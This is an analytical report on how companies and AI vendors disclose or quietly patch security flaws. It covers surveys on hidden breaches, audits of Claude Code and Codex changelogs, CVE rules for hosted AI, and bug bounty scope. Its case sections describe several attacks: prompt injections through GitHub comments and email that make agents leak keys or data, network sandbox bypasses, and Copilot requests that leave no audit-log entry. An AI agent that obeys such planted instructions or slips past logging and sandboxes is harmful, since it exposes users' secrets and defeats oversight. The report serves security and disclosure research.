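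Sussman compares the result with 42.0% in 2023 and 57.6% in 2025, but the surveys differ too much to establish a trend. The 2023 survey had just over 400 respondents, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees, according to Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams told to keep breaches confidential* (2023). The 2025 survey had three times as many respondents and included companies with as few as 500 employees. It also replaced Spain with Singapore, which had the highest rate of any country surveyed, at 75.7% (Bitdefender, 2025).

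An instruction to keep quiet also doesn't prove concealment, because the analyst who receives it may not know that the legal department has already told the regulator, and may be wrong about whether the law required a report. A more useful finding from the 2023 survey is that 30% said they had kept a breach confidential.

Some security leaders do not report breaches even to their own boards. ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Breaches Go Unreported as AI-Driven Threats Surge, 2025 Report Finds* (2025) describes a survey by VikingCloud, another security company, in which 48% of cybersecurity leaders had failed to report material breaches to their boards in the past year. Fear of punishment by the board was one of their main reasons. Heavier fines on companies could make this underreporting worse if boards blame their security teams for the fines.

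The main surveys on breaches of AI systems come from HiddenLayer, which sells protection for such systems. HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 85% supported mandatory breach disclosure, but 53% admitted they had withheld breach reporting for fear of backlash. The report's web page gives the sample as more than 500 security professionals. The previous edition, also with 250 respondents, found that 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI-related breach because they feared damage to their reputation. With samples of 250, chance alone could explain the rise from 45% to 53%, and the wording also changed.

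The 53% is also ambiguous. In the same survey, 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI breach in the past 12 months. If the 53% referred to AI breaches in that year, more than three quarters of the respondents who did know would have had one and not reported it. The question more likely covered other breaches or a longer period. The 31% is more informative, because these organisations could not have reported a breach even if they had wanted to. HiddenLayer has an interest in that figure too, since it sells detection.

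### From companies in general to AI vendors

The share-price studies, interviews and surveys are most consistent on motive. Amir and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits is the real reason for much of the silence, the lawyers interviewed were trying to limit what plaintiffs could obtain, and survey respondents worried about reputation and backlash. All of these count against disclosure in the payoff calculation. The evidence is less consistent on how much of the silence is deliberate, because the dark-web data and HiddenLayer's survey both suggest that companies never detected many breaches, and none of the methods gives a reporting rate.

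Most of the survey respondents work for organisations that use AI, not for vendors, and the share-price studies cover listed companies of every kind. AI vendors may disclose more than these companies do, since technology companies were more likely to disclose in both share-price studies, perhaps because they are better at finding breaches or face more lawsuits if they hide them. But outsiders can check a vendor of a hosted service less easily than a retailer whose customers notice fraudulent charges on their cards.

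When customers conceal breaches, vendors can also miss flaws in their own products. Suppose a bank discovers that a prompt injection made its AI assistant leak account details, and tells nobody. The assistant's vendor may never learn of the attack, so it cannot fix the flaw or warn other banks that use the product.

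## Comparing what vendors fixed with what they announced

Researchers can identify the security fixes a vendor shipped by examining its software, then check which ones the vendor announced. Unlike surveys, this method does not depend on what employees are willing to admit. An unannounced fix, or silent patch, also shows that the vendor knew something was wrong, which a surge of stolen data on the dark web does not. However, the vendor's engineers may have mistaken the flaw for an ordinary bug, and the patch does not show that anyone exploited the flaw.

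A researcher usually starts with the changelog, the list of changes a vendor publishes with each new version. She picks out the changes that affect security and notes which version contained each fix. If the source code is public, she can also read the code change itself, often with the engineer's explanation. To check that the flaw was real, she can run the same test on the versions before and after the fix. She then looks for a security advisory or CVE record that lists the same fixed version and describes the same flaw.

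### More than 30 fixes in two months

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs on the developer's own computer and can edit files and execute commands there, so a flaw in its safeguards can expose everything on that machine. In *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*, Pik (2026) examined every Claude Code release from April to early June 2026 and found more than 30 fixes relevant to security. One closed a loophole that let Claude Code run any command once it had permission to search for files. Another fixed a bug in how it handled companies' rules about which outside tools it may connect to, where a single faulty entry made it discard all the rules without warning.

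Pik's team reproduced several of the flaws on older versions. He is chief technology officer of Backslash Security, which sells a tool for tracking which versions a company's developers run, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger of old versions. He also credits Anthropic with patching quickly and documenting its fixes better than anyone else.

Because of that documentation, most of these fixes were not completely silent. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists 38 changes for version 2.1.113, released on 17 April, and labels three of them "Security". A fourth entry describes a fix for a flaw that let commands run without the user's permission outside the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. This entry has no label and appears between entries about missing messages and the wording of a confirmation. A customer who read all 38 would have learned of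 the flaw, but Pik counts about 30 updates in May alone.

Customers who don't read changelogs depend on automatic updates, which are on by default. For a developer working alone on a laptop, this is better than an advisory, because the fix arrives without any effort. It works less well for companies that pin a version, which means they keep one they have tested and upgrade on a schedule. Some regulated organisations switch updates off. Copies installed through certain package managers do not update themselves, and a session left open for days keeps running the version it started with.

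CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* reports that developers typically wait a week or more before upgrading because new versions can be unstable. It counted 16 versions of Claude Code in the first half of June. A company that tests each version before using it especially needs to be told which updates are urgent.

OpenAI's Codex, a competing tool, does not update itself. In *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*, Rapoport (2026) applied Backslash's method to 14 Codex releases from 30 April to 18 June and listed a dozen security changes, none of which had a CVE record. Codex is open source, and its release notes link to the code changes and the engineers' reasons for them. One fix stopped a malicious project from running its own code when a developer reviewed changes to the project. The engineer's explanation cites an internal security ticket,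 so OpenAI had recognised the problem as a security matter.

Rapoport's team also tested a different flaw directly and found that version 0.135.0 accepted a type of connection that version 0.136.0 refused. OpenAI did not hide any of this from people who read its code, but a company relying on a vulnerability scanner would have received no alert and would have had to install the update itself.

### How many of the fixes had an advisory

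Claude Code's flaws are also disclosed in security advisories, so Pik overstates in writing that a changelog entry is the only notice users get. Corgea's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* listed 27 advisories for the product in late July 2026, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), published on 24 July, adds another. Some concern very serious flaws, such as the sandbox escape described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), which has a severity score of 10 out of 10. That advisory gives the version that fixed the flaw and credits the researcher who reported it.

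Pik published only 14 of the fixes, so outsiders can check only those against the 28 advisories. None of the 14 has an advisory. Only one of the 28 advisories concerns a flaw that Anthropic fixed in the versions Pik reviewed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) describes the flaw as a command that saved Claude's answers where other users of the same computer could read them. Pik may have counted this fix without publishing it. So by late July, at most one of his 30 or more fixes had its own advisory.

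Others may have followed, because Anthropic often publishes a CVE record long after the fix. The release dates of three fixed versions, set against the publication dates that the tracking site CVELogic lists, give these delays:

| Flaw in Claude Code | Fixed version released | CVE record published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands could trigger before the user trusted a project | 26 March 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 40 days |
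| Commands could write to protected folders | 26 November 2025 | 6 February 2026 | 72 days |
| Fake web addresses could pass as trusted ones | By 3 October 2025 | 3 February 2026 | At least 123 days |

With delays this long, a fix from April might not have received a record until August. Vendors usually wait to give customers time to update, but that reason is weak for the flaws on Pik's list because the changelog had already described them publicly.

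Some of the 14 fixes may not have deserved an advisory. For example, the file-search loophole affected only users who had already granted a broad permission, so Anthropic could reasonably regard the fix as a tightening of its rules. But GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) covers an earlier flaw in which the same search command let an attacker run other commands without the user's approval. Anthropic published an advisory for that flaw in February but had not published one for the April fix as of late July.

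The difference may lie in who found the flaw. The February advisory and the three others described above all thank an outside researcher. Pik states that Anthropic found every flaw on his list, although the changelog does not name finders. Four advisories are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern would make sense. An outside researcher expects credit and can publish if the vendor does not, while a vendor's own employee usually can't. OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE numbers makes a similar distinction, although a customer on an old version faces the same risk whoever found the flaw.

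### Two holes in Claude Code's network sandbox

Claude Code's network sandbox lets users list the internet addresses that the assistant's commands may contact. This limits the damage from a prompt injection, because an attacker who tricks the assistant into reading a password still cannot have the password sent to an unapproved address. Anthropic made the sandbox generally available on 20 October 2025. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, has since publicised two flaws that defeated the sandbox.

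The first flaw reversed the strictest setting, so a user who approved no addresses got no restriction. Another developer raised the problem publicly on 18 November, and Guan reported it independently three days later. Anthropic fixed the underlying library on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November. The fixes were fast, but the changelog described the repair as a correction to how the software looked up addresses. Users could not tell from this entry that their sandbox had been off.

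Anthropic issued a CVE record in December, but it covers only sandbox-runtime, the library that Claude Code uses, and gives the flaw a low severity score (GitLab, *CVE-2025-66479*, 2025). *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Guan asked for a separate record for Claude Code and that Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library". This reasoning has some logic, since separate records for every product that uses a faulty library would fill the CVE list with near-duplicates. But many customers know only the name of the product they installed, and a search for flaws in Claude Code would not have turned up this one.

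The 26 November version also fixed the protected-folder flaw in the table above, and Anthropic published a Claude Code record for that flaw in February 2026. That record happened to give customers still on an older version a reason to update, but they still had no reason to check whether any data had left their machines while the sandbox was off.

The second flaw affected users who had used a wildcard to approve a group of addresses, such as every address ending in a company's domain. An attacker could disguise a forbidden address so that the sandbox treated it as approved. Guan reported this flaw through Anthropic's bug bounty on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. On 20 May he published his findings and complained that Anthropic had issued neither an advisory nor a CVE record and had left the fix out of the changelog.

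Anthropic replied that its own security team had found and fixed the flaw before Guan's report. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the company made the code change public on 27 March and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan accepts these dates. He told Lyons that a vendor can reasonably decide not to issue a CVE record, but that "the advisory is a must".

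The dates explain why Anthropic treated his report as a duplicate, but not why it told users nothing. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed out to Lyons that "anyone can view" the code change, but a customer would have had to follow the code of a little-known library and recognise what the change meant. Attackers looking for new flaws have more reason to do this than customers do. The change was public for four days before any version of Claude Code contained it, and attackers who noticed it in that time might have exploited the flaw.

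Without an advisory from Anthropic, customers who did hear of the flaw could not easily tell which version was safe. Anthropic named 2.1.88 and Guan named 2.1.90, probably because Anthropic withdrew 2.1.88 soon after its release. That package had accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code, as *Inside Claude Code* describes. The changelog goes straight from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89, and its entries for 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 do not mention the network sandbox. If 2.1.88 contained the fix, 2.1.89 presumably did too, but the changelog does not confirm this. OffSeq's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* (2026) still advised users that 2.1.88 or later was safe.

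Without such an advisory, public warnings came only after Guan published his findings. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, published *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) on 21 May, a day after Guan and seven weeks after the fix. The OECD's public incident monitor entry, *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), relies on press coverage and notes that nobody had reported a confirmed case of exploitation. That is only mildly reassuring, because affected users had no reason to search their logs until Guan published and advised them to treat the five and a half months before the fix as a possible data leak.

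### Missing entries in Microsoft's audit logs

The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot can find and summarise a company's files. When it reads a file for an employee, an audit log should record the access so that the company can later check who saw what. On 4 July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that some of these entries were missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that an employee could cause the omission deliberately by wording a request in a certain way, but that it could also happen by chance, as it did for the researcher. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

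Microsoft told the researcher that it would complete a fix on 17 August and had no plans to inform customers. Pistachio quotes Microsoft as explaining that it assigns CVE numbers when customers need to take action, whereas this fix would reach them automatically. When the researcher objected that Microsoft's published policy was different, Microsoft added that it had classed the flaw as "important", not "critical". The researcher concedes that this second reason fits the policy, but thinks the policy is wrong.

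Customers had nothing to install, as Microsoft said, but the fix could not restore the entries already missing from the log. Suppose an employee used Copilot in June to read confidential files and then left to join a competitor. If the company investigated in October, it would find no trace in the log and might conclude that nothing had happened. With a notice, it would have known not to trust the log for that period and to look for other evidence. Organisations legally required to track access to personal data, such as American hospitals, would have had even more reason to want a notice.

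The usual reason for secrecy, protecting customers who are slow to update, did not apply once Microsoft had fixed the flaw, because Copilot is a hosted service. The flaw and Microsoft's silence about it also made each other worse, because customers would have needed the missing log entries to discover that someone had misused Copilot.

### Three bounties and no advisories

Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, found a prompt injection that worked on agents from three vendors. They called it "Comment and Control". The agents work on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. An outsider could hide instructions in a comment or a title and so make an agent reveal the passwords and access keys available to it. All three vendors confirmed the problem and paid a bounty, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents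 Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports:

| Vendor and agent | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the problem critical and blocked one of the agent's tools |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub, Copilot Agent | $500 | Classed the problem as a known architectural limitation |

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub all paid bounties for reports of flaws in their AI agents, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and paid in November, after raising its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. GitHub at first dismissed the finding as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid in March 2026.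 The article describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but SecurityWeek gives the amount. These payments are useful evidence because a vendor that pays for a report can't say it overlooked the report or failed to recognise a security problem.

The vendors can fairly argue that this flaw could not be fixed the way an ordinary one is, because language models cannot reliably separate the material they are working on from instructions hidden in it. Any agent that reads strangers' comments and holds passwords is therefore at some risk, and an advisory telling users to install a particular version might have given them false confidence. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle if someone adapted it, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the new protection.

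An incomplete fix makes a warning more useful. Customers could have protected themselves by giving the agent fewer tools and passwords, or by keeping it away from strangers' comments. Anthropic added to the security advice in its documentation, which may have helped new users, but a company that had set up the agent months earlier had little reason to read the documentation again. If that company had pinned an old version, it did not get the partial fix either.

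### Fixes that outsiders cannot see

These comparisons work only when a vendor leaves evidence of a fix that outsiders can see. Guan's second sandbox flaw does not appear in Claude Code's changelog, so a review like Pik's would have missed it. The changelog also takes slightly more work to read, because by November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had collapsed the long lists of bug fixes on its web page and readers have to open each one. Hosted services provide even less to compare. The Copilot flaw came to light because a customer-side log happened to be wrong in a way that an outsider could see.

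The method makes open vendors look worse than secretive ones. Backslash could count fixes in Claude Code and Codex because Anthropic publishes a detailed changelog and OpenAI publishes its code. Pik warns that vendors with fewer public fixes may simply be disclosing less.

No one can calculate from these cases how often AI vendors patch silently. Guan publicized three of the four flaws described in detail here, so they partly reflect which products he chose to test. Pik's list covers one product for about two months, and he decided which fixes counted as security fixes. Calculating a rate would require a complete list of a vendor's security fixes and an agreed test of which ones deserve an advisory. Comparing AI vendors with other software companies would require the same count for both. Only the vendors have such lists now, although the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many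 software products to publish the vulnerabilities they have fixed.

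## What CVE records show about AI services

The CVE list is the closest thing to a common count of software flaws across vendors. It held more than 300,000 records when runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* examined how often people dispute them. Outsiders can't reliably use the list to compare AI vendors, because flaws in their products don't all have the same chance of getting a record. The vendor usually decides first whether a flaw gets a record, and vendors differ widely in how they treat flaws in hosted services.

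### How a flaw gets its number

Anyone can request a CVE number for any vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's request page. The request goes first to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose published scope best fits the product, which for a flaw in ChatGPT or Copilot is the vendor. If the vendor declines, a CNA of last resort can number the flaw. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the list, is a CNA of last resort and also a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs.

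Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, a vendor's refusal has different consequences depending on whether the flaw is already public:

| Situation | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The flaw is public, and the vendor declines to number it or does not answer within 72 hours | The Root decides whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must have another CNA number it within 72 hours of learning of the refusal |
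| The flaw is not public, and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability | The requester has to open a dispute |
| The flaw is not public, and the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but will not number it | A requester that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope can number the flaw or ask a CNA of last resort to do so |

A researcher can weaken the vendor's control over the CVE number by publishing, but publishing before a fix exposes users and may cost her the bounty. Since August 2026, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must also offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that would interfere with assigning it and publishing the record. A vendor that takes requests only through a bug bounty with a strict secrecy clause would lose its first right to assign the number.

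The 72-hour clock should start only once someone has determined that an issue is a vulnerability, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme. A vendor can therefore spend weeks on that question without missing the deadline. In one case the Board discussed, a vendor did not regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. Another CNA took the researcher's side, opened a dispute with MITRE and eventually published the record itself.

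Under the procedure in CVE Program (2022), disputes went first to the CNA responsible for the product, and the losing side could appeal to that CNA's Root. VulDB's *CNA Rules* dates the revised procedure to July 2025. A disputed record can stay on the list with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the programme's podcast We Speak CVE, notes that the tag can be temporary or indefinite.

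A CNA can also reject a published record, which leaves the number on the list with a reason for the withdrawal. This happened to CVE-2026-35022, a record about Claude Code. The stated reason, reproduced by Vulners, was that Anthropic's help text documented the behaviour and warned people to use the mode involved only in trusted folders. The decision is consistent with the rules, which let CNAs treat well-documented behaviour as intended, but the warning protects only people who read the help text.

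### Hosted services before and after 2024

Until August 2024, only the company that owned a hosted service could assign a CVE number to a flaw in it, and only if customers or other companies had to act to resolve the flaw. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v3.0*, in force from 2020, explained this limit by stating that the numbers exist to help two or more parties communicate about a flaw. If the vendor could fix the flaw alone, nobody else seemed to need a number. The gap in Copilot's audit logs would not have qualified, because customers didn't have to do anything to fix it.

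The CVE Program's August 2024 rules forbid a CVE Numbering Authority to decide whether to assign a CVE ID based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud software or AI. They also require the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" on any record whose products exist only as hosted services. At its 2024 workshop, the CVE Program explained that a flaw affecting only the online version of Word would get the tag. An administrator who sees the tag knows there is nothing to install, which answers the complaint that assigning CVE IDs to flaws in hosted services would swamp security teams with useless work.

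A CNA can still decline to assign a CVE number to a flaw in a hosted service for other reasons, such as considering it minor. The rules recommend a number if a flaw could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. Customers of a hosted service often do need to assess the risk, but the vendor judges its own flaws against this test. *CNA Rules Version 4.0 update and impact to glibc CNA?* (O'Donell, 2024), a message to fellow developers of a widely used software library, points out that CNAs still decide what harm is "significant".

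Hosted software was also still treated as ineligible for CVE records after the rules changed. A researcher complained on the Full Disclosure mailing list that CVE-2025-34411 and CVE-2025-34412 were no longer eligible, although the vendor had acknowledged both flaws. Art, another contributor to the list, replied that the restriction on hosted software had been removed. He thought the CNA should have kept both records and added the hosted-service tag. Both remain rejected, so a later count of flaws in hosted software would miss them.

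### How five AI vendors treat hosted flaws

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), able to assign CVE IDs to flaws in their own products. Microsoft has the clearest record of doing this for hosted AI services. In June 2024, it announced that it would assign CVE IDs to critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security company Aim Labs found that an attacker could e-mail someone instructions that made Copilot send internal data to the attacker, without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired its servers and published CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. SearchLeak, a later flaw in a hosted service, is recorded as CVE-2026-42824. GCVE's *Microsoft Azure OpenAI* lists another, CVE-2025-53767,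 which has the maximum score of 10 and affects the service through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models.

These records weaken the argument that the CVE system cannot handle hosted AI. They are an incomplete list of Microsoft's hosted flaws, because Microsoft's 2024 promise covers only critical ones and so excluded the audit-log flaw. Google Cloud announced a similar policy for critical flaws in November 2024, but it did not clearly cover consumer products such as the Gemini app.

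OpenAI has a narrower policy. It generally does not number flaws on its own servers, and it numbers flaws in the software it distributes only if they are exploitable and important. This policy may barely comply with the rule on technology type, and only because of the word "generally". It could also weaken OpenAI's claim to decide first whether a flaw gets a number, because the CVE rules treat advance notice that a CNA will not assign numbers as a refusal. A researcher who had published a server-side flaw could therefore argue that the Root should take over at once.

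CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* includes CVE-2025-7021, a flaw in the hosted agent Operator that could trick users into typing their passwords into a fake full-screen page. The record appeared in July 2025, four months before OpenAI's policy, under which a similar flaw might now get no CVE number.

The other flaw is in Atlas, a browser that people install. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), Atlas gave pages on OpenAI's websites access to privileged functions, which an attacker could have reached through a second flaw, in OpenAI's online forum. The record contains advice to update the browser, and mentions the forum's flaw only as a way to exploit the browser's. The fixed version's number appears to include a date in October 2025. If so, the record came out more than seven months later, on 4 June 2026.

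*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) only on 28 July 2026, so earlier records for Claude Code came through other CNAs. Anthropic's scope includes "services", which could cover flaws in the hosted Claude assistant, but a scope defines what a CNA may assign CVE IDs to without requiring it to assign any.

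In July 2025, Amazon assigned CVE-2025-8217 to a compromised version of its Amazon Q coding extension, after an intruder inserted malicious instructions into it. Customers had installed the extension on their own machines, so we can infer little from this case about how Amazon would treat a flaw in a hosted assistant.

### Can a model's behaviour be a vulnerability?

OpenAI's CVE policy also excludes what it calls AI model safety vulnerabilities, such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A vendor that thinks a model's own behaviour cannot meet that definition will leave a whole class of failures off the CVE list.

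NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to models. It compares attacks on a model with attacks that extract a database's contents through a badly written web application. The database answers queries as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the attacker's queries. A model that follows a hostile prompt is likewise processing input as usual, and the surrounding application should have limited who could send prompts and what the output could do.

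NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a problem in an AI model should get a CVE number. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property. The second is whether a number would help users find and fix a problem in that particular model, or would only record that all models are open to this kind of attack. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case. It makes an exception for a model that someone has deliberately backdoored by poisoning the training data, because users can identify the compromised file and replace it.

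The opposing view is that a flaw should count as a vulnerability if it affects security. If an e-mail makes an assistant send private files to a stranger, the files are no longer confidential, whether engineers trace the cause to the model or to the code around it. On this test, that prompt injection is a vulnerability. A jailbreak that produces an offensive poem would not qualify, because it has no such effect.

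The CVE Program's rules partly support this view. They direct CNAs to look for a security impact, and they allow for new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change. If a CNA still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, the rules recommend assigning a number.

Other rules favour NVIDIA. Getting past a detection method known to be imperfect does not normally count as a vulnerability, and most jailbreak filters are imperfect. If many products share a function that cannot be used securely, the rules also call for a single CVE number. So if no language model could safely read text from strangers, every assistant with that weakness would share one number, and customers would learn nothing about a particular product. But if developers can make such an assistant safe, for example by keeping passwords away from it, each assistant without that protection should get its own number.

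EchoLeak's CVE record lists the application, Microsoft 365 Copilot, rather than the model inside it. If one company makes both the model and the assistant, that company should disclose the flaw whichever one the record lists. Both sides can therefore accept that NVIDIA's argument does not excuse a vendor's silence about its own assistant.

The harder case is a flaw that a vendor fixes by retraining. Suppose a vendor finds a phrase that makes its model ignore instructions to protect customer data, and trains a new version that resists it. Other companies may have built products on the old version and keep using it for months. A CVE number would identify the version they should stop using, which is the kind of help NVIDIA looks for in its second question. NVIDIA has an interest in this debate because it publishes models, but its argument would attribute many of the flaws to software frameworks,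 which it also makes.

### Why the list is hard to search for AI flaws

Researchers struggle to count AI-specific flaws even among those with CVE numbers. CNAs label CVE records with categories from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of flaw types. The category for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. By 17 November 2026, two years after the category was introduced, only 29 records cited it.

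The two newest records concerned an open-source program called DeepSeek-Reasonix and a monitoring tool whose chat assistant could reveal its hidden instructions. Their CVE numbers came from the security companies VulnCheck and VulDB, not from the products' makers.

The true number of prompt injections on the list is probably much higher. Under the category's guidance, another label may suit jailbreaks and attacks through third-party documents, and many of the most serious attacks on agents come through such documents. The CVE Program recommends CWE labels but does not require them, and since August 2026 a CNA that does not yet know a flaw's type can publish a record without one. Searching the descriptions also misses cases because vendors use different words. Microsoft, for example, describes EchoLeak as "AI command injection" in its record.

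The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to fill many of these gaps. The American standards agency NIST runs the database and adds severity scores, flaw types and machine-readable product names to CVE records, which scanners use to find affected software. On 15 April 2026, NIST announced that it would do this for only three groups of flaws, according to the security blog post flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*:

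- flaws that attackers are known to have exploited
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in software that a presidential order on cybersecurity classes as critical.

NIST gives the remaining CVEs the lowest priority and no scheduled date because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. A flaw in a popular coding assistant may still get higher priority if a federal agency uses the assistant, but a flaw in a start-up's new agent probably won't.

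The change makes the vendor's entries more important. NIST had not added an assessment when it last modified its page on the Atlas flaw, seven weeks after publication. OpenAI had supplied a severity score of 6.0 and a flaw type, so the record was usable, but customers had only the vendor's opinion of how serious the flaw was. NIST asked for ideas on modernising the database in August 2026. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to the wider CVE system.

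### When a rising count is good news

Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws, and Project Glasswing, an effort to use it on important software. Many of the flaws it found were old, including one that had survived in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, so the rise does not mean that software had suddenly become worse. Each new CVE record of this kind makes a previously unknown flaw known, and users are usually safer afterwards if a fix exists.

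Most of the flaws that AI finds have not reached the CVE list. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of other people's software, but those reports had led to only 230 CVE records, or about 4.5%. This is not a reporting rate in the usual sense, because many maintainers were still working on fixes, and Anthropic warns that some of the reports it sent without outside review may be false alarms. Some maintainers did fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so silent patches are not unique to AI vendors.

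The CVE Program is trying to speed this up. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would, for six months, let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's software. A person would have to check each finding, and the company would have to notify the supplier before publishing it. If the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company would tell the supplier that it may choose any CNA, and the AI company could publish a record itself after 72 hours if nobody else had done so.

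The pilot will probably add many records about ordinary software and few about AI products, because participants must not assign CVE IDs to flaws in the products of a supplier that is a CNA. If OpenAI found a flaw in Claude Code, for example, it would have to leave the assignment to Anthropic. The pilot also calls for a CVE ID for every publicly disclosed flaw that meets the CVE Program's criteria, whatever its severity. That is a higher standard than OpenAI's policy sets for its own products.

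CVE counts are also poor evidence of which AI vendor's products are less secure. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities* counted 39 CVE records for Anthropic's products by August 2026, while public trackers show only a handful for OpenAI's. Most of the difference could arise because Anthropic publishes advisories for Claude Code, whereas none of the fixes to OpenAI's Codex that Rapoport listed had a CVE record.

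### Flaws on the list and incidents off it

A CVE record doesn't have to say whether anyone exploited the vulnerability. EchoLeak's record would look much the same if an attacker had stolen email from a hundred companies before Microsoft fixed the flaw. Microsoft said separately that no customers had been affected, but outsiders couldn't check this because the relevant logs were on Microsoft's servers.

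The main public record of which flaws attackers have exploited is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Radical Notion found one of Anthropic's 39 flaws in it. An entry means that CISA has reliable evidence of at least one attack, but it doesn't include the number of victims. The other 38 flaws may never have been exploited, or may have been exploited without anyone noticing.

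CISA's catalogue, which many security teams check first, also lists only flaws that have a CVE number and a clear remedy. A vendor's decision not to number a flaw in a hosted AI service can therefore keep evidence of attacks out of the catalogue, however many attackers have used the flaw.

An AI vendor's agent can also break into another organisation through a weakness in that organisation's own website. Any CVE record would name the website's software, so a search for the AI vendor's name would not return it.

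## Audits of bug bounty and disclosure terms

Many of the flaws described so far became public because outside researchers insisted, often while working under rules the vendors had written. The terms of a bug bounty set out which flaws a vendor will pay for, when researchers may publish and what legal protection they have. Some vendors instead run disclosure programmes, which have similar rules but pay nothing. Most of these terms are public, so anyone can compare them without the vendors' cooperation.

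### Which AI flaws vendors agree to hear about

In the broadest comparison, Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 of 264 AI vendors. They chose the vendors from nine AI product categories maintained by the market research firm Gartner, because many companies that advertise AI hardly use it. For each vendor, they searched the main bounty platforms, search engines, the company's own site and the standard file where websites post security contacts, and they found 168 policies. About 40% of the vendors paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address.

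Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI in these documents. Companies that build models did better than the rest, as 48% mentioned AI and 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms that had none. The team split the AI passages into 422 units and sorted them by subject. Two authors separately coded the same 100 units and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82), and one of them coded the rest.

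The table shows how often the policies placed six kinds of flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

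These shares are based on very few policies, so one more vendor accepting reports of hallucinations would raise that share from 14% to 25%. The overall pattern is more reliable. Vendors tend to accept flaws described by their effect on security, such as access to another customer's data, and to exclude flaws described by what the model wrote. Piao and colleagues suspect that vendors welcome reports of model extraction because it threatens their intellectual property.

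The study sorts the 264 vendors into three profiles. Forty-six are "proactive" and state how to report AI flaws, 115 are "silent" on the subject, and 103 are "restrictive". The last label is a little misleading, since only seven of the 103 refuse AI reports and the other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind. The study counts Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among the most supportive vendors. It places OpenAI with those that send AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel, but OpenAI has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

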